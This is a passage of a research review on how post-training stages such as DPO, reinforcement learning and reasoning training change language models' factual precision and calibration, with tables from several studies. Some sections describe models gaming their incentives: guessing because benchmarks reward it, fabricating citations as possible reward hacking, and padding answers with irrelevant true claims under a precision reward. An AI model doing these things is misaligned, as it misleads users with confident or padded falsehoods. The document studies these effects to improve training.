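A fair comparison would score all three checkpoints on only the people that all three described. If the SFT checkpoint averaged 49% on that group, the later stages would have improved only the choice of whom to describe. If it averaged 34%, the gain would come from better biographies. The comparison should also report the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer, since answer length differs between checkpoints. Becker and colleagues compared their Qwen models this way, and the public OLMo checkpoints could be tested the same way.

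It is also unclear why refusals jumped from 9 to 200 during DPO. Qwen 3 32B may often respond that it does not recognise an obscure name, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model makes up an answer. Training on such pairs would teach OLMo to decline. GPT-4.1 may also have rated refusals above obvious fabrications. The preference data are public, so researchers could count how often the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is not, then train a model without those pairs.

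### How preferences can lower accuracy

For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities from the model in training, $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities from a fixed copy made before DPO, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. The formula only compares the two responses, so truth affects training only through the choice of which response to prefer.

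An experiment on OLMo 3 Think shows how much the contrast between preferred and rejected responses matters. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered the model's benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same responses paired with much worse ones raised it to 72.9. The model can learn from any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected responses, including accuracy, style, willingness to refuse and length.

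Length is a particular problem because automatic judges tend to favour longer, more detailed responses. Ettinger and colleagues found this bias in GPT-judged pairs. They also found that larger models write longer responses, so pairs made without a judge have the same bias. Training on these pairs with DPO then makes answers longer. Since additional detail tends to be less reliable than the opening facts, precision can fall while the judge's scores rise.

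Lin and colleagues measured this effect in 2024. They used their OpenAssistant-trained Llama 2 70B to judge how well its own responses to 20,000 further prompts followed instructions, then trained on those preferences with DPO. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's answers to the earlier model's 72.9% of the time. The new model's biographies were 22% longer, but their precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3%. The average biography gained 3.5 supported claims and 8.2 unsupported ones, so only about 30% of the net addition was supported.

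In the same study, longer answers were sometimes more precise. On 241 fact-seeking requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6% even though answers became 64% longer. On FAVA, precision fell from 54.4% to 52.9%. The number of unsupported claims per answer rose on all three sets. Elaborating may be worthwhile on a familiar topic but not on an obscure person.

Preference optimisation can also reduce factual accuracy when the preferred responses contain facts that the model does not know. Lin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies it had written with retrieval to those it had written from memory. The model's precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. Unsupported claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography, while supported claims fell slightly. Unfamiliar facts have a similar effect in supervised fine-tuning, but the drop here was much larger.

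OLMo's preference data carry some of the same risk, because Qwen 3 32B probably knows many facts that a 7-billion-parameter model does not. The biographies show no such collapse in precision, although refusals make them hard to interpret. The WildHallucinations results are clearer. After DPO, the average answer had 1.9 more supported claims and 0.9 more unsupported ones, so about 68% of the net increase was supported, compared with 77.9% of the claims before DPO. This is consistent with extra detail being less reliable, but the effect is small and the two checkpoints did not answer exactly the same prompts.

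AlpacaEval 2 approximates human preference by having a model judge which of two responses is better, and it adjusts the score for length. During DPO, OLMo 3 7B Instruct's score on this benchmark rose from 21.8 to 43.3, while its precision on WildHallucinations fell by 1.3 points. A large gain in preference score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's claims are true.

### Short factual questions

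PopQA asks short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Both Allen Institute reports give scores on it after each stage.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
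| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

All four OLMo models gained about four or five points during DPO and lost between one and seven during reinforcement learning. Random variation is an unlikely cause, since repeated runs of the same model on PopQA differ by only about 0.2 points. A longer run of reinforcement learning on the 32B Think model lowered its score by another point, to 30.9.

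The final 7B Instruct model did worse than its SFT checkpoint on PopQA but much better on biography precision. PopQA gives no credit for refusals, while biography precision excludes them. If the model became more cautious about obscure subjects, its PopQA score would fall and its precision would rise, even if it knew as much as before.

Other scores also suggest that the 7B Instruct model did not lose knowledge generally. It scored 69.1 on MMLU both before and after reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on a sample of SimpleQA questions, with access to web search, barely changed (79.8 and 79.3). But MMLU covers different facts from PopQA, and search can supply what the model fails to recall. Separating the wrong PopQA answers from the refusals would show more directly whether the model lost knowledge.

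Answer length may also have raised the DPO checkpoints' scores. The OLMo team counts a PopQA answer as correct if the expected name appears anywhere in it, so a response that mentions several candidates is more likely to be marked correct. If so, this is another reason why the gain need not mean better recall.

The Tülu 3 models show almost no change, except that the 70B model lost 2.3 points during DPO. Their recipe differs in several ways. Lambert and colleagues took some of the preferred responses from the SFT model itself. They also divided each log-probability term in the DPO loss by the response's length, which reduces the influence of length on training. During reinforcement learning, they did not use a model to judge chat responses.

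The tests also differed in how many worked examples came before each PopQA question: 15 for the 8B and 70B Tülu models, three for the 405B model, and none for the OLMo models. Examples with short answers encourage a model to answer briefly too, which would hide changes in answer length or how often it refuses. The flat Tülu scores are therefore decent evidence that the later training stages had little effect on the facts stored in the model, but weak evidence about how it behaves in an ordinary chat.

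DPO raised the Tülu models' scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, from 46.8 to 56.1 for the 8B model and from 55.7 to 67.9 for the 70B model. Neither model improved on PopQA, which suggests that a model can get better at rejecting popular errors without recalling more facts.

### Can the change be credited to a stage?

The three OLMo checkpoints come from one small model whose developers applied these stages in one order, so they do not show what DPO or reinforcement learning does in general. Each stage used different data as well as a different method, and started from the model the previous stage produced. The developers also trained several candidates at each stage and chose among them using benchmark scores, answer length and informal testing.

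Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on OLMo 3 7B Think both with and without DPO beforehand. The model's MMLU score rose from 74.9 to 77.4 without DPO and to 77.9 with it, while DPO alone left the score at 74.8. The MMLU gain came from reinforcement learning and hardly depended on DPO. But this is a reasoning model, each result comes from a single run, and the comparison includes no test of recalled facts or long answers.

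Evidence on output diversity suggests that the data matter at least as much as the method. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much their meanings differed. Relative to the base model, OLMo 3 Think lost 62% of this diversity during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% during DPO. The Instruct model had lost 38% by the end of supervised fine-tuning and lost another 23% during DPO. Reinforcement learning then increased diversity slightly in Think and reduced it slightly in Instruct. The same three methods had different effects because the data and starting points differed, and factual accuracy could easily behave the same way.

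A better test for accuracy would start several DPO runs from the same SFT checkpoint. One would use the released preference pairs, another would drop the pairs that teach refusal, and a third would match the lengths of the two responses in every pair. Reinforcement learning could follow each run, and could also start directly from the SFT checkpoint. Scoring all the resulting models on the same answered prompts would show whether the 21-point rise in biography precision depends on DPO itself, the few thousand refusal pairs, or the later reinforcement learning.

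## Does post-training make models more certain of false answers?

Post-training usually makes models more certain of false answers to short factual questions. Base models tend to be about as confident as their accuracy justifies, while many post-trained models are overconfident. Two groups of researchers found this using different measures of confidence, but neither tested long answers. The size of the effect is much less certain, and DPO is probably only part of the cause.

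### Measuring confidence

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate its confidence in an answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low.

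Calibration matters because confidence is an easy way to catch errors. A system can send answers with 40% confidence to a person for checking, but it would let through a wrong answer with 97% confidence. The wording of an answer is not much help in catching errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one.

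Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measure confidence with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, it is

$$\bar{p} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}.$$

Suppose a name has three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 98% and 99%. The first token largely settles whose name it is, and the others complete it. The probability of the whole name is 58%, but the geometric mean of the three is 83.5%. A three-token answer with "95% confidence" on this measure has a total probability of only about 86%.

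Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort $N$ answers into groups with similar confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 45 right, that group is off by 20 points. If it gives another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right, that group is exactly calibrated. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$.

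### Confident errors before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as confident if its geometric mean probability was at least 95%. The table gives figures before and after post-training. The fourth column is calculated from their counts of confident right and wrong answers.

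| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
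| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

After post-training, the models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. This happened because they gave two to four times as many confident answers, including many more correct ones, and a confident answer was three to ten times as likely to be wrong. The higher error rate matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a confident answer.

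These errors were also hard to filter out. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question, 68.4% of the errors kept recurring, so asking again would often not expose them. Discarding the least certain fifth of Mistral-7B's confident answers raised accuracy on the rest only from 74.6% to 77.7%. Telling Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" when unsure eliminated about three-quarters of a sample of its confident errors, but also about a third of the correct answers in a matching sample. The same instruction eliminated only 8% of Mistral-7B's confident errors.

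### How far to trust these figures

The paper's tables are inconsistent. A second table, covering the same number of questions, lists 63 confident errors for Mistral-7B before post-training and 1,630 after. For Qwen3-8B it lists 92 and 924, a 10-fold increase, whereas the other table shows a 35-fold increase for that model, the largest in the study. All versions of the figures show a rise of about tenfold or more when the post-trained models use their normal chat format, so the direction of the change is much more credible than any particular multiple.

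The fall in accuracy is not credible on this evidence. A breakdown by question set in the paper's appendix shows Mistral-7B's accuracy rising after post-training, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also describes calibration getting worse even when accuracy improves.

Scoring is a smaller worry. A program marked an answer correct if it contained an accepted name for the right answer, so it could have marked unusual but correct answers as errors. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false. They did not check the low-confidence answers or those marked correct, so the audit supports the counts of confident errors better than it supports the accuracy figures.

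The chat format could also make a model more confident. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving post-trained models the question without the markers that normally surround a user's message.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the increase in confident errors, but their counts suggest that the format plays a larger role than that. Removing the format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. What remained was still 4 to 14 times the base models' level, so the format doesn't explain all of the increase.

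The comparison is confounded because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to give only the name, while the bare prompt had neither. Without them, a post-trained model may answer in a full sentence, which changes the geometric mean.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoid several of these problems in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore counted as one answer, and answer length had no direct effect on confidence. Every prompt contained five worked examples. Across more than 650 tests, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and many of the post-trained models were overconfident. This is the best evidence for the general finding, but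 it does not support a figure of 10 or 35 times.

### Which training stage adds the confidence?

Huang and colleagues also tested the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B. Wrong answers averaged between 2.6 and 3.5 tokens at every stage, so length should not distort the comparison much. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, so lower entropy means the model is more certain.

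| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 63 | 4.2% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Every post-training stage added confident errors. SFT quadrupled their number, and DPO added the most. Lambert and colleagues' PopQA scores for the same model stayed at about 29% from SFT to the final version, so the extra confidence in the later stages did not come from knowing more.

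Answer length did vary in a second family, built on an earlier Mistral-7B, where the average wrong answer grew from 3 tokens in the base model to 13 after SFT and 41 after DPO. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model wrote full sentences, and ordinary choices of phrasing lowered the geometric mean. With the threshold at 80% instead of 95%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 compared with 1,341).

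In a long answer, the bias can also go the other way, so that the measure overstates the model's confidence. If the token that settles a name has a probability of 15% and the other 39 tokens have 99.9% each, the geometric mean is 95.3%. The measure is therefore unsuitable for biographies, and these results cannot show how confident a model is in each claim in a biography.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested closely related Mistral models with their own method. The SFT version was better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. They explain this through the training loss. In pretraining and SFT, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct text. If a model chooses between two answers, gives its preferred one 70% and is right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, and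 training tends to make such easy improvements. DPO and reinforcement learning do not use this loss, so they have no equivalent pressure towards calibration.

This argument applies only to questions like those in the training data, and SFT data may not resemble a factual test much. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that instruction tuning makes models overconfident on MMLU whichever dataset they are tuned on. Label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than fully certain of each token, reduced this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. SFT therefore seems able to cause overconfidence without DPO.

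### The widening gap in DPO

Huang and colleagues' explanation centres on the gap between the two responses in a preference pair. With the same symbols as in the DPO formula in the previous section, the gap is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)},$$

and the loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Its slope is

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\bigl[-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr] = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

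which is negative however large the gap becomes. Widening the gap always lowers the loss.

Suppose the two responses name different directors of an obscure film, and the model has not learned who directed it. Training still rewards a wider gap. The model cannot widen it by recalling the answer, so, on this account, it increases the difference between its scores for competing tokens, which makes it more certain without gaining any knowledge of the film. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a similar idea from earlier work, "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences leads a model to neglect alternative answers that may be correct.

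The pressure to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows, but never reaches zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the slope is $-0.05$ at a gap of 0, about $-0.012$ at 20 and $-0.0007$ at 50. The formula applies only to the pairs in the training data, so only experiments can show whether widening those gaps makes the model more certain about unrelated questions.

The proposed remedy is to cap the gap:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M)\bigr), \qquad M = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right).$$

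Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches the cap $M$, widening the gap further brings no benefit. The cap is lower when the fixed copy is less certain, as measured by $H$, the entropy of its first-token probabilities. $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are settings.

In their main test, Huang and colleagues used DPO to further train an already post-trained Mistral-7B model on 3,000 preference pairs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training. After one pass through the pairs, it made 1,630 with standard DPO and 1,591 with the capped version, or 2.4% fewer. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the capped version, the reported 35.3% reduction.

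Nearly all of that reduction came from preventing an increase in confident errors, since the capped model finished only 3.5% below where it started. It still made many times more confident errors than the base model. But the experiment supports part of the explanation, because limiting the gap prevented most of the growth in confident errors under repeated training. It also preserved accuracy, which was 47.6% after eight passes, compared with 43.8% under standard DPO.

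Making the cap depend on uncertainty seems to make little difference. In a smaller test on 2,000 questions, standard DPO produced 153 confident errors, compared with 142 for a fixed cap and between 138 and 143 for the adaptive versions. With $M_0 = 3.8$, $\gamma = 1$ and Mistral's average entropy of about 0.9, the adaptive formula lowers the cap by only about 8%.

Two results fit poorly with DPO as the main cause. The post-trained Mistral-7B in the five-pair comparison is version 0.3. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, according to public descriptions, this version was made with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning from human feedback. If it had no preference training of any kind, DPO cannot explain its 14-fold increase. And when Huang and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen3-8B, the gap between its leading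 tokens did not grow uncontrollably, and the cap made almost no difference. They attribute this to Qwen's high initial entropy, but high entropy means the model is uncertain, which is where their theory predicts the most trouble.

### Do evaluations reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, look for the cause in how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

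Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess correctly on 4 of the rest. It scores 64 if it guesses and 60 if it declines, but guessing produces 36 false answers. A developer who picks models by benchmark score would choose a model that guesses over one that declines.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

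$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 75%, each error costs three points, so the model that guesses scores −44 and the one that declines still scores 60.

A model can guess without being overconfident, for example by giving its answer a probability of only 10%, but right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning can encourage certainty as well as guessing. Suppose a model's three candidate answers have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being right. It would be right 38% of the time if it sampled them in those proportions and 50% of the time if it always gave the first, so the reward favours putting all the probability on the first. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning with such rewards harms calibration, and that adding a penalty for misjudged confidence improves it. This could help explain the rise during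 Tülu 3's RLVR stage, although that stage rewarded mathematics and following precise instructions, not recalling facts.

The weak point in the argument is the step from benchmarks to training. Vempala calls it "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about joint work with Kalai. Developers choose models partly by benchmark scores, but nobody has trained otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules and followed them through a full release process. OLMo 3 also refused more often as DPO and reinforcement learning progressed, which shows that post-training can discourage guessing.

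Changing the reward during training changes how often a model guesses. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B received full credit for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. It had rarely declined to answer before this training, but afterwards it declined 55.2% of PopQA questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The reward was extreme, however, since a model could have earned full credit by declining every question.

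*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested a related prediction on 12 checkpoints of open-weight models, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% in post-trained models. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in the original base models, as one would expect if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not. A model that had only learned to follow instructions might also invent a citation when asked for one, and the study cannot separate the two causes because it did not vary the reward.

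Long answers complicate the incentive, because the model must decide whether to add each further claim. Measures designed for long answers can reward guessing too. With $s$ supported claims out of $n$, and $s$ below the target $K$, the F1@K formula simplifies to $2s/(n+K)$. Adding a claim with a probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected score whenever

$$p > \frac{s}{n+K} = \frac{F_1@K}{2}.$$

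An answer that scores 60% therefore gains from any extra claim with more than a 30% chance of being right. Factual precision, by contrast, can penalize claims that are probably right. If 90% of an answer's claims are supported, adding one with an 80% chance of being right lowers the expected score. To set the threshold deliberately, a developer would need a model whose confidence in each claim is reliable. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) tries to train such a model.

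## Does training models to reason, or rewarding factual accuracy directly, help?

Training a model to reason has mixed effects on its factual accuracy. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answers more short factual questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3, but evidence supports a smaller share of the claims in its long answers. Rewarding accuracy directly has produced clearer gains. In one experiment, the share of supported claims in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims also rose. But when another team reran two such methods, the share barely changed. No study has tested these methods over several turns of conversation.

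### Reasoning models and long answers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of long reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mostly on mathematics and coding problems.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. They checked the claims in the answers with VeriScore and had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each pair.

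| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

QwQ was less precise than Qwen-2.5 partly because it wrote much more. Its biographies averaged 10.7 supported claims, compared with 10.1 for Qwen-2.5, but dividing these counts by precision suggests that unsupported claims roughly doubled, from about 28 to 58. Length explains less of R1's lower precision, since R1 made fewer supported claims than V3 and more unsupported ones. GPT-4o still preferred both reasoning models.

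Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding neglects factual accuracy. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because the models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their post-training.

### Short questions

On short questions, R1 comes out ahead. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that it answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for V3, and 79.0% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 76.8%. They sorted reasoning models by how developers had trained them:

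- All four models with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 points.
- The three models with reinforcement learning alone did worse on TriviaQA, by 5.6 to 29.9 points, and two of them also did worse on SimpleQA.
- The five models with fine-tuning alone lost 0.4 to 9.6 points on average across the two tests. Four of them lost less than three points.

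Yao and colleagues conclude that models need both stages, but the baselines in their comparisons also differ. They compared three of the four models in the first group with instruction-tuned models or with the same model's non-thinking mode, and all the others with base models. If ordinary instruction tuning lowers accuracy somewhat, this difference alone would make the first group look better.

The largest losses may also have little to do with stored knowledge. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone often got stuck repeating the same flawed line of thought or gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning, and both can happen even when a model has stored the fact.

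### The same model with and without thinking

Some models can answer either directly or after thinking, so the two modes can be compared without differences in training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, used TriviaQA to test five sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking turned wrong answers into right ones on 11.74% of all questions and right answers into wrong ones on 7.50%. Accuracy therefore rose by 4.2 points, from 52.2% to 56.4%, but after thinking the model wrongly answered about one in seven of the questions it had got right without thinking. The net gain was between 3.7 and 6.9 points for all five sizes.

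When the model answered correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it, the thinking often contained phrases such as "But wait", which suggests that the model sometimes abandoned a correct answer while thinking. Some answers might have changed only because the model answered a second time. Running the non-thinking mode twice would show how many.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can miss cases where thinking first makes a model less accurate, because it compares answers written after thinking only with one another. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it answers directly and 60% when it thinks first. A correct answer after thinking scores well above the 60% average, so training reinforces it, even though direct answers are right more often. Wang and colleagues put both kinds of answer in the same comparison group. With equal numbers of each, the group average is 70%, and answers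 written after thinking fall 10 points below it on average. They report better factual accuracy on several sets of short questions, with no loss in mathematics.

The closest equivalent for long answers is HalluHard, in which Fan and colleagues varied how much two proprietary models reasoned about legal questions. The figures are hallucination rates over three turns.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
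|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

From low to high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 improved by 3.1 points and Claude by 1.4. GPT-5.2's total gain seems far larger than Claude's, but most of it came from turning reasoning on, and the study includes no Claude result with reasoning off. Both models also cited more distinct sources at higher effort, which gave them more details to get wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low, although reasoning models had higher hallucination rates than other models in its tests.

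The benefit also depends on the subject and the model. With its default reasoning, GPT-5.2 did better on law, research and coding questions but slightly worse on medical ones. DeepSeek's average rate was slightly higher in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode. On a separate set of short questions, GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often when it reasoned, especially about obscure things, while DeepSeek tended to decline less often. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective thinking makes a model better at detecting gaps in its knowledge.

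### What could reconcile these results?

Part of the conflict comes from what the tests measure. Accuracy on short questions is the share answered correctly, so a model can score higher by recalling more facts even if it also guesses more. Precision in a long answer falls with every false claim the model adds. A short question specifies the fact to recall, and thinking gives the model several attempts to find it. When a model writes a biography, it chooses which facts to include, and thinking may bring up more doubtful claims.

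*HalluWorld* (2026) found a similar split in questions about information supplied to the model. Extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% when the model could find the answer by reading carefully, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% when the model had to work out what would happen next.

Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain R1's and QwQ's low precision, since GPT-5.2 usually hallucinated less in long answers when it reasoned. Differences in how developers train models to reason are a more plausible explanation, but OpenAI does not publish its method. A better test would be to have the Qwen3 models write the same biographies with and without reasoning, then compare the numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

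### From preference pairs to factual rewards

Developers can also train models directly for factual accuracy. Early examples are Tian and colleagues (2024) and Lin and colleagues' FLAME. Both had a model write several answers to a prompt, scored them with an automatic evaluator, and used DPO on pairs of answers to make the more accurate one more likely. Because the model wrote both answers, the preferred one was less likely to depend on facts the model did not know.

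Preference pairs have two weaknesses. The more accurate answer in a pair is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, so DPO may teach the model to write less. Researchers also usually collect the pairs only once, so any errors in the preferred answers stay in the training data.

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers, which raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%. DPO on pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10% then raised it to 67.8%. But in comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's only 37.8% of the time. On Qwen3-8B, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a smaller gain from DPO, from 38.1% to 46.6%.

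More recent methods use online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and receives a reward for each. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The result depends heavily on how researchers define the reward.

### Why precision alone is a poor reward

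A reward that counts only errors encourages a model to say less, since even an empty answer contains none.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a strict reward that gives one point only if every sentence in an answer has support. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, cutting an answer from 20 claims to eight raises its chance of earning the point from 12% to 43%. A reasoning model based on Llama 8B behaved much as this predicts. The share of its answers with every sentence supported rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, while the average number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6. Its coverage of the key points in each question fell from 36.4% to 16.3%.

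Chen and colleagues instead combine precision, detail and relevance. For an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J,$$

where $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The settings $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control the weight of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

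Here is an invented comparison of a short answer and a long one, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, assuming that the judge prefers only the long one:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 4 of 4 | 32 of 40 |
| Ordinary precision | 100% | 80% |
| Precision term | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Detail term | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| Relevance term | 0 | 0.100 |
| Total reward | 0.816 | 0.915 |

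The 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero has a large effect on short answers, and here it reduces the short answer's lead from 20 points to two. The detail term almost cancels the remaining lead, and the judge's preference puts the long answer ahead.

Chen and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different parts of this reward:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original model |
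|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision-only reward, the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. It did not shorten its answers to a few safe claims, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that it had few details about his work, then listed facts about immigration law. The most precise model in the table was also the one GPT-4o rated lowest. The researchers chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as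 their main model, so their headline result does not use the detail term.

Training and testing both used VeriScore, though with different underlying models. Because VeriScore gives no credit for inconclusive claims, training may also have taught the model to choose facts that are easy to confirm online. Human checks of the answers would help show how much of the 23-point gain comes from fewer false statements.

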